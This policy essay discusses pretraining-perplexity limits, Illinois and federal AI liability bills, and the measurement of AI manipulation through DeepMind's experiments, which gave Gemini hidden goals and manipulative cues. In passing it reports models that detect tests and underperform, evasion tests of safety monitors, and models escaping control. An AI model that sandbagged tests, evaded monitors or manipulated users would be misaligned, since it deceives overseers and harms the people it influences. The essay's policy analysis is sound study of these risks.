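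Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and his proposal also mentions "other measurements". So Kaplan's evidence counts against a limit on loss alone, which OpenAI hasn't quite proposed. But Kaplan also argues that if developers can't lower their loss any further, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller models, and that this stage has alignment problems of its own. This would resemble Japanese carmakers adding weight to their cars to reach an easier fuel target. Developers would comply with the limit while moving their effort to something that could be less safe.

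Perplexity and training compute have different blind spots, as the table shows.

| Source of capability | Training compute | Perplexity | Score on capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger pretraining run | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Better pretraining methods | Missed | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted | Missed | Counted |
| More computation during use | Missed | Missed | Counted if the test allows it |

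The second row contains the best argument for perplexity. TheZvi quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who, speaking personally, thinks perplexity is a much better measure than compute alone because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. On the last row, overfeed.news reports Pachocki saying that written reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so Ord's objection to compute thresholds applies to perplexity limits too.

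Capability tests, shown in the last column, also have weaknesses. Once models master a test, someone has to write a harder one. Lorica observes that loss has remained informative while many tests have become obsolete. A model that detects a test may also perform below its ability, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory, and Pachocki expects models to get better at detecting tests.

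### What the sudden fall in loss means

How long a limit would hold depends on how quickly loss is falling. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. A company that agreed to a limit of 0.70 might therefore reach it well before anyone had built the monitoring tools it was supposed to wait for.

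But the later rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and got the benefit of two years' research all at once. Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in those terms. On this account, part of the steep fall is catching up, and the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. TheZvi mentions Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement but doubts that it is, though OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Other developers could help settle the matter by publishing comparable data, because OpenAI's backlog wouldn't produce the same bend in their curves.

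The capability indexes don't show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR published on December 5. Models differ in how well they use a long output, such as many tokens of reasoning, and perplexity doesn't measure that. If models were steadily getting better at using long outputs while pretraining wasn't improving, their test scores would have kept rising even though their loss hardly changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. The hypothesis fits Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 well.

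### Comparing companies and checking the numbers

Applying the same loss limit to every company requires a common way to measure loss, which the published figures don't provide. Each company measures loss on its own data, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two curves. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If the first divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, its average loss is 0.80 per token. If the second divides it into 1,500 tokens, its average is 0.67, which is below a limit of 0.70, while the first model's average is still well above it.

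Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing perplexity per token would make Anthropic look much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. They seem to be right, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. Using a common set of test documents is also feasible, though somebody would have to keep them out of everyone's training data.

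Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem. A developer near a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse in testing, not better as carmakers did. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a company could raise its measured perplexity without giving up useful capabilities, and that auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch it. Crude attempts would be easy to spot, but it would be harder to judge whether a company that changed its training objective had a genuine reason. The EU had similar trouble telling tuning from fraud in diesel cars.

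Larsen and colleagues worry more that, under a limit, companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods without applying them to a large model. If the limit later loosened, a company broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump quickly. They also think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce an AI that does research better than people, and that this AI could then get around the limit. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. A delay is useful even if companies later make up some of the delayed progress, and companies could amend a flawed standard more easily than they could agree on a first one.

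That seems a fair assessment of perplexity as one measure among several, though much depends on a reviewer that nobody has named. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that exceeding a limit is safe, even when it is. A better measure wouldn't solve that problem. The mortgage rule at least specified which documents a lender should collect. A developer that reached a loss of 0.70 would have to show that people could monitor its model, and no agreed test for that exists.

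According to Faisal, Kaplan's alternative has three parts: a capability score that developers measure after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, because the strongest models are often not available to the public. The evasion tests measure the danger most directly, so a developer would find it harder to pass them without reducing the risk. But their results would be harder to reduce to one number that is comparable across companies.

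Faisal describes a related proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company that trained a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days after training before using it for AI research. Like the 90-day wait for executives who sell stock, this rule would be easy to define, and an auditor with access to the company's records could check it. But a powerful model is just as useful after the wait, whereas an executive's inside information has usually lost its value by then. The wait would therefore help only if people used the time well, such as by testing the model and fixing the problems they found.

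## Liability shields for AI developers

The American laws on training compute impose extra safety duties on some developers, but they don't protect anyone from lawsuits. In 2026 Illinois considered a bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over some of the worst accidents an AI model could cause. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The state eventually enacted a different law that has no liability shield.

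### What SB 3444 offered

State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing to train. It would make their developers immune from liability for "critical harms," which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

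- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it

To get the immunity, a developer had to meet three conditions:

- It didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report at release, summarizing its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

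Most injury lawsuits against companies allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Recklessness is much worse and usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A developer that was careless but not reckless would therefore have been immune.

The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security. But the developer chose the thresholds, and the bill set no minimum and required no audit. The protocol also had to explain "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so the developer could apparently have complied by saying it wouldn't use any. Read literally, the second condition covered only what the developer did before release, although the protocol had to describe monitoring afterwards. A developer could skip both documents if it didn't expect a new model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar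 way.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, or by signing an agreement that gave a US federal agency access to its models and helped the agency evaluate their risks. These routes are better than publishing a document, because someone outside the company looks at the models. But the immunity didn't depend on what the agency found. Complying with another state's similar framework would also have counted, and the act would have lapsed once overlapping federal rules existed.

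### A number for the harm and none for the care

Unlike the 90-day wait for executives, which measures something the executive did before the trade, a count of 100 victims measures what happened after a model went wrong, not how careful its developer was. Suppose one developer spends $50 million on testing and another spends almost nothing, but both publish a protocol and follow it. Both are immune if each company's model contributes to 120 deaths, but victims can sue both for negligence if each contributes to 90. The difference between 90 and 120 deaths may depend on the weather or on how crowded a building was.

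Strangely, the shield also applies at or above the figure instead of below it. In a lawsuit over 95 serious injuries, the developer would try to prove that there were five more, while the victims would have to argue that there were no others. Both sides could dispute the count, because the bill doesn't define a serious injury or say whether the harm must come from a single incident.

The shield would also make some precautions unprofitable. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident, and the damage is equally likely to be $600 million or $1.5 billion. If the developer must pay for any accident, its expected liability is $21 million, and a $10 million precaution that halves the chance of an accident saves it $10.5 million. If the developer is immune when damage is $1 billion or more, its expected liability falls to $6 million, and the same precaution saves $3 million, less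 than it costs.

A safeguard that limited the damage would look even worse to the developer. An emergency shutdown that reduced a loss from $1.5 billion to $900 million would raise the developer's liability from zero to $900 million. Leaving out the shutdown for that reason might well be reckless, but the victims would have to prove recklessness.

A better argument for limiting liability for very large accidents is that no company can pay more than it owns and insurers won't cover an unlimited risk. The nuclear industry is the usual comparison. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, US law makes nuclear companies pay for accidents regardless of fault, and the Price-Anderson Act led to industry-funded insurance pools. The pools paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. SB 3444 would have limited liability without requiring insurance. Charlie Bullock, a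 researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, partly because insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are.

### Supporters, critics and the bill's fate

OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill, warning that "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" would add friction without improving safety much. This is a reasonable argument for uniform rules but not for making careless developers immune, because states could adopt identical safety duties and still let victims sue.

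*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports criticism of the bill from two legal scholars. Anat Lior of Drexel University says a company's state of mind doesn't usually matter legally when its activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove with AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card."

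Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as he described it, was broader than the bill, which wouldn't have covered ordinary accidents or reckless developers. But by April Cunningham was also backing away from the liability shield, writing that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land.

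SB3444 had no final version. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times and sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

### The Illinois bills without a shield

Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which uses similar figures for a different purpose. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for preventing unreasonable catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from using or releasing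 a model that posed such a risk. The state attorney general could have sought up to $1 million per violation.

The harm figures in SB 3261 define the dangers developers must plan for. The test of care is the word "unreasonable," which is a standard, so developers cannot be sure how a court will apply it. The bill also covered harm to children from popular chatbots. Munis reports that it would have made developers liable when a model hurt a child, but the text only sets penalties for breaking the bill's own duties, such as failing to publish a plan or report an incident.

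Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a third bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 3261 does and closely follows the laws in California and New York. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in January 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on what it finds. The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements, such as writing and following a safety framework, but doesn't certify that a model is safe.

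Illinois's frontier AI safety law carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law gives victims no new right to sue, so they still have to rely on ordinary injury law. The firm also describes a "safe-harbor provision" for developers that follow an equivalent federal standard, but the provision only spares them from duplicate requirements.

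CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that match industry practice became law. The fate of SB 3444 suggests that legislators were also unwilling to go far in shielding developers.

### The federal proposals

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control.

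TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the proposed procedure for blocking a model. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report a risk of that size. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

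Critics objected to the figures. TechSpot joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently weren't a problem, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported complaints that the draft lets technology companies dictate how many deaths are acceptable. The criticism is partly unfair, since the figures limit only one emergency power and closely match those already in state law. But if no other agency can act, the federal government couldn't stop a model that was certain to kill 40 people.

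The figures are also harder to apply to a forecast than to an accident. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another is almost sure to cause 40 deaths. The first model's expected death toll is 100, more than twice the second's. The government's power to block the first model would depend on whether a judge considers a 1 percent chance an "imminent" risk. Press accounts of the confidential draft mention no minimum probability.

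Anthropic says the draft represents the proposals it published in June. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) argues that following federal rules should not in itself give a developer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. Federal law treats compliance with car safety standards in much the same way. Anthropic's position on liability differs from SB 3444 much more than the similar figures suggest.

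The draft does seem narrower than the June framework in another respect. The framework would let governments block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm," which need not be imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic also has an interest in a single procedure with a judge. On June 12 it announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it under export control law to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

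In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but no text was public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it would still allow ordinary injury lawsuits.

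Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu reported in October (*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

### Shields that a developer has to earn

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, has proposed a shield that requires much more of developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025), the government would license private organizations to write safety standards and audit developers against them each year. Certification would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

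Ball compares developers to phone companies, which don't have to compensate people whom a caller defrauds. The comparison works best for ordinary misuse and is less convincing if a model gives a customer expert help they couldn't get elsewhere, because a telephone doesn't provide such help.

Ball expects competition between certifiers to keep their standards up to date. But developers would choose and presumably pay their certifier, so they might prefer the easiest one. To prevent this, the government could revoke a careless certifier's license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. This penalty may be so strong that a government would hesitate to use it against a certifier with several large clients.

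Ball also suggests that the shield could stop at a certain amount of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer might have only a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care, or no protection at all. SB 3444 does the reverse, with a shield that starts at a certain amount of harm. The table compares how the proposals use harm figures.

| Proposal | Figure | What happens above it |
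|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | 100 victims or $1 billion, inclusive | The developer can be immune |
| SB 3261 and SB 315 | Risk of more than 50 victims or $1 billion | The developer must plan for the risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 victims or $1 billion | The government can ask a judge to block the model |
| Ball's optional limit | For example, $500 million | The developer's protection weakens or ends |

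California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange in which developers certified by a state-approved private body would get legal protection in injury lawsuits. Other states have offered a defense to companies that follow the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as enacted, gave a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed this framework or an equivalent one. A 2025 Texas law has a similar defense for companies that discover a violation through their own review while substantially following NIST's guidance. Both defenses apply when the state attorney general sues, so they don't block injury lawsuits.

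These state defenses reward companies for looking for problems, whereas HIPAA's "actual knowledge" condition gives hospitals a reason not to look. But NIST's framework describes how to manage risks and sets no passing score, so companies can follow it with very different levels of effort.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) defends voluntary private standards as the most promising "second-best" approach when ideal regulation isn't possible. An essay in The Dispatch points out that companies will join a private system only if liability is burdensome enough to be worth avoiding. A law like SB 3444 would therefore undermine a certification scheme, because companies could get protection by publishing two documents instead of passing an audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts a role for private certifiers but says the government must always be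 able to act when they fail.

### When full immunity makes sense

The economic case for a shield is strongest when courts make mistakes and those mistakes stop useful projects. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, model this with two kinds of project. Some are safe, so extra precautions would be wasted, and others are unsafe and need them. After an accident, the court can see whether the firm took precautions but sometimes misjudges whether it should have. The firm's expected profit is

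b − e − cp − L,

where b is the project's value to society before any accident, e is the part of that value that goes to other people, c is the cost of precautions, p is 1 if the firm takes them and 0 if it doesn't, and L is its expected liability. The government can't subsidize firms to make up for e.

Take projects worth $100 million each and accidents that cost $1 billion. The figures below are made up but satisfy the model's assumptions.

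| | Safe project | Unsafe, no precautions | Unsafe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 4 percent | 8 percent | 4 percent |
| Expected harm | $40 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| Cost of precautions | None | None | $30 million |
| Net value to society | $60 million | $20 million | $30 million |

Suppose the court misjudges a quarter of the projects of each kind. Damages have to be $500 million to make unsafe firms take precautions, because 8 percent × 75 percent × $500 million equals the $30 million cost. But a safe firm faces a 4 percent chance of an accident and a 25 percent chance of losing in court, so it expects to pay $5 million. If its share of the project's value is $4 million, it abandons the project, and society loses $60 million.

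A regulator can help by certifying safe projects in advance. It will sometimes certify an unsafe one by mistake, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that the right shield depends on how bad that mistake is. In this example, an unsafe project without precautions is still worth $20 million to society, so certified firms should have full immunity. If accidents cost $1.3 billion instead, the same project would create $100 million of value but $104 million of expected harm, so certified firms should pay reduced damages. If the least profitable firms keep $2 million of the value, their formula gives damages of $200 million, which deters some unsafe firms but no safe ones.

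The regulator also has to be good at telling safe projects from unsafe ones. With these numbers, immunity is worthwhile only if at least 44 percent of certified projects are safe, and the reduced damages are worthwhile only if at least about 92 percent are. In each case, the share of safe projects among those the regulator rejects also has to be below the same threshold.

This gives little support to SB 3444. Careful and careless developers can both publish a protocol, so publication alone gives almost no information about which projects are safe. The case for full immunity also weakens as the possible harm grows, though the model assumes that every accident does the same amount of harm, so it doesn't directly apply to a shield that depends on an accident's size. Ball's certifiers would fit the model better if they were accurate.

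The model applies only when fear of lawsuits stops projects that would benefit society. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think full immunity might make sense for vaccines but not for airplanes. Companies that spend over $100 million on computing for a single AI model don't seem easily discouraged. Small developers might be, but SB 3444 wouldn't have protected most of them.

Some of the other assumptions also fit AI poorly. Firms in the model can't influence the regulator's judgment, and courts can always tell whether a firm took the right precautions. Firms can also pay whatever damages a court orders, which might not be true after a catastrophe.

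### How a low minimum can reduce safety

Certification standards can also be too weak, and a weak standard can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen when a general developer makes a model with some level of safety and a specialist, such as a medical software company, improves it before selling it. The paper assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, that the companies share the revenue, and that each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

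In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety and the companies split it evenly. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.50. Each earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which it already exceeds. The general developer can then add no safety of its own and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist's profit is only 0.0049, but that is enough to keep it in business. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

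That drop is small, but a weaker minimum can cause a larger one under the same formulas. At a minimum of 0.38, the general developer still gains by adding nothing, so safety falls by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, adding nothing would lose it too much revenue, so the minimum has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some minimum below the unregulated level will reduce safety however the two companies split the revenue, as long as both get some.

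Setting minimum safety levels for both companies can work much better. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Neither company would do this on its own, because each needs to know that the other will do its share.

The model treats safety as a single number that customers can observe and will pay for. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but much less so for an AI system that could help someone make a weapon, because most victims wouldn't be customers. The model also makes the minimums compulsory and leaves out lawsuits, so it doesn't directly describe a liability shield.

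Still, the result is relevant to Ball's proposal, which would protect the general developer when customers misuse its model. If certifiers required little of the developer, most of the pressure to prevent misuse would fall on the businesses that build on the model, much as it falls on the specialist here. The specialist can fix some problems, but it may not be able to see how the developer trained the model or remove dangerous knowledge from it.

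## AI manipulation: what can be measured and where a line could be drawn

The Illinois bills define a catastrophe by the number of deaths and the dollar amount of damage. Manipulation by an AI model is harder to measure, because someone who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot may have heard a good argument, a dishonest one or a mixture. The EU bans some AI manipulation, and researchers have run experiments with tens of thousands of participants to measure how AI models influence people. Neither the ban nor the experiments have yet produced a number that would reliably separate manipulation from honest persuasion.

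### How manipulation differs from persuasion

Two chatbots might sell the same washing machine in different ways. One truthfully tells a customer that the machine uses little water and has a five-year warranty. The other tells a customer that only two machines are left, although the warehouse is full, and that a good parent would already have bought one. Both customers may buy the machine at the same price.

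*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), defines rational persuasion as influence that is open about its goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is one form of manipulation, but coercion is separate because it takes options away.

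On this view, manipulation always does some harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for themselves. The study calls this process harm. If the person also acts against their own interests, there is outcome harm too. Researchers measure process harm by looking at what the model writes, but to measure outcome harm they have to find out what people believe and do afterwards.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that the definition of manipulation varies between medicine, politics and law, and that scholars still dispute it, but finds deception or trickery in all the versions. A sincere but relentless appeal to guilt might not count as manipulation if deception or trickery is required, though it could under DeepMind's definition, so two honest auditors could score the same chatbot differently.

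### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, applies only if a practice meets every part of a long definition. Take a chatbot on an investment site that tells a retired customer an offer ends tonight, when there is no deadline. The customer moves €20,000 from savings into a risky fund and loses €9,000. An authority would have to establish that:

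- a company placed the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it
- the system used subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, such as the invented deadline
- the technique had the objective or effect of "materially distorting" the customer's behavior by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision
- the customer therefore made a decision they would not otherwise have made
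- this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to the customer, someone else or a group

The Act doesn't attach a number to any of these terms. The case would be weaker if the customer had lost €90, or had already decided to buy the fund before opening the chat.

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, issued on February 4, 2025, are non-binding. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines call for a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique and the distorted behavior. They give the example of dark patterns (misleading interface designs) that are likely to cause significant harm.

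For chatbots built on general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also call for the provider to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards and user controls. They don't specify what share of manipulative replies, or how large an effect on users, would make those measures inadequate.

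The code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't fill the gap. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in practice. But the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. The code only helps a company show compliance with the duties for general-purpose models, so following it doesn't protect the company from the ban in Article 5.

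### The difficulty of proving harm

Many critics of the ban focus on the words "significant harm." Krook argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent the harm a chatbot can do by reinforcing someone's negative feelings over weeks or months of conversation. One of Krook's examples is a user with an eating disorder who received weight-loss advice from a chatbot. The same advice might be harmless to another user, and each message might look insignificant by itself.

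The Act's recitals, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, recognize that harms like this can accumulate over time. But an authority would still have to separate the chatbot's influence from that of the illness, the user's family and everything else that happened in those months. The recitals also state that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behavior when outside factors cause the distortion.

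Experiments can't settle the question before release because it would be unethical to cause participants significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. Researchers have to study small stakes, such as a $3 bonus, and infer what might happen with someone's savings.

There are no decided cases either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 in the year after the ban took effect. It dates the start of enforcement to August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the enforcement rules apply only from August 2, 2026. When the Commission asked member states whether the list of banned practices needed changing, most saw no need, largely because they had little experience with it.

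### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The DeepMind study, from March 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to measure manipulation itself. It had 10,101 participants and consisted of nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's own models.

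Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned each of them at random to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit instructions.** The model had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Hidden goal only.** The model had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
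- **Information cards.** In this control condition, participants read one-sided cards and didn't talk to a model.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. They could also ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could ask for advice or give up some of the bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

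The table gives the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. "Strengthened" means someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the promoted side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Switched" means someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

| Subject and outcome | Explicit instructions | Hidden goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
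| Policy: strengthened | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Policy: switched | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40 | 39 | 34 |
| Policy: donated | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Finance: strengthened | 49 | 42 | 17 |
| Finance: switched | 65 | 62 | 35 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Health: strengthened | 59 | 50 | 58 |
| Health: switched | 55 | 41 | 46 |
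| Health: asked for advice | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions and won signatures more often than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. The small increase in donations could have been due to chance. The model had its largest effects in finance, where explicit instructions also strengthened opinions significantly more than a hidden goal alone. In health, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened opinions less than the cards did, while explicit instructions made people switch more often than either the cards or the hidden goal alone.

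These differences between topics don't all come from the model. The health cards were written as reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which made the model look weaker by comparison. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because of its safety training. In finance, some people may simply have understood the funds better after asking questions about them.

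The effects also differed by country, with 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US showing a significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to act on the model's suggestions about policy and health, although their opinions strengthened less. A company that tested its chatbot only on British adults would therefore learn little about its effect in India.

### Counting manipulative cues

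After consulting outside experts, the researchers chose eight manipulative cues to look for in the model's replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating or inventing dangers
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging a group of outsiders
- making people doubt those around them, including the news media
- making people doubt their own perception or memory
- false promises
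- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They did this only for the policy conversations. With explicit instructions to use these cues, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal.

These figures make a maximum cue rate a natural candidate for a safe harbor, though Akbulut and colleagues don't propose one. Their results suggest that a limit between 8.8 and 30.3 percent, say 15, would fail the model with explicit instructions and protect the model with only a hidden goal, although the two had similar measured effects on participants. The model with only a hidden goal got 46 percent of its opponents to switch sides, compared with 31 percent for the cards.

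This inference rests on one model and one subject, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the effects were equal. Explicit instructions produced 3.7 percentage points more switching, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true advantage could be almost 10 points. They also had a clearer advantage on some outcomes in finance and health, but there are no cue counts for those subjects to show whether the cues were responsible.

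There is still a reasonable case for limiting cues. If manipulation is wrong in itself, a chatbot shouldn't try to make people feel guilty or afraid even when the attempt fails. But Article 5 is about distorted decisions and significant harm. A safe harbor based on cues would protect a company whose model distorted decisions in some other way.

A developer could also lower the rate without making the model less manipulative. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, but participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained them. They were more likely to do so when the model disparaged outsiders or cast doubt on other sources. If the cues caused these differences, a developer could pass the test by removing appeals to fear and guilt, and end up with a model that manipulates people more effectively. But the cues may not have caused them, because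 the model might have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting.

The rate also depends on how the chatbot divides its text into replies. The developer could halve the rate by splitting every message in two, or by adding small talk, without removing any cues. Counting conversations instead of replies would prevent this. It would also give a higher rate, because if each of five replies independently has an 8.8 percent chance of containing a cue, about 37 percent of conversations will contain at least one. But a long conversation with one lapse would count the same as one full of threats.

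The list doesn't include made-up statistics, so a chatbot that invented a study showing that a policy had cut crime by 40 percent could score zero.

### How many replies, and who judges them

Checking even a simple limit takes a lot of data. If 1 percent of a model's replies contain a cue, the chance of finding none in 300 independent replies is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Finding no cues in 300 replies therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A service that sends 10 million replies a day could still be sending almost 100,000 with cues. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 replies with no cues.

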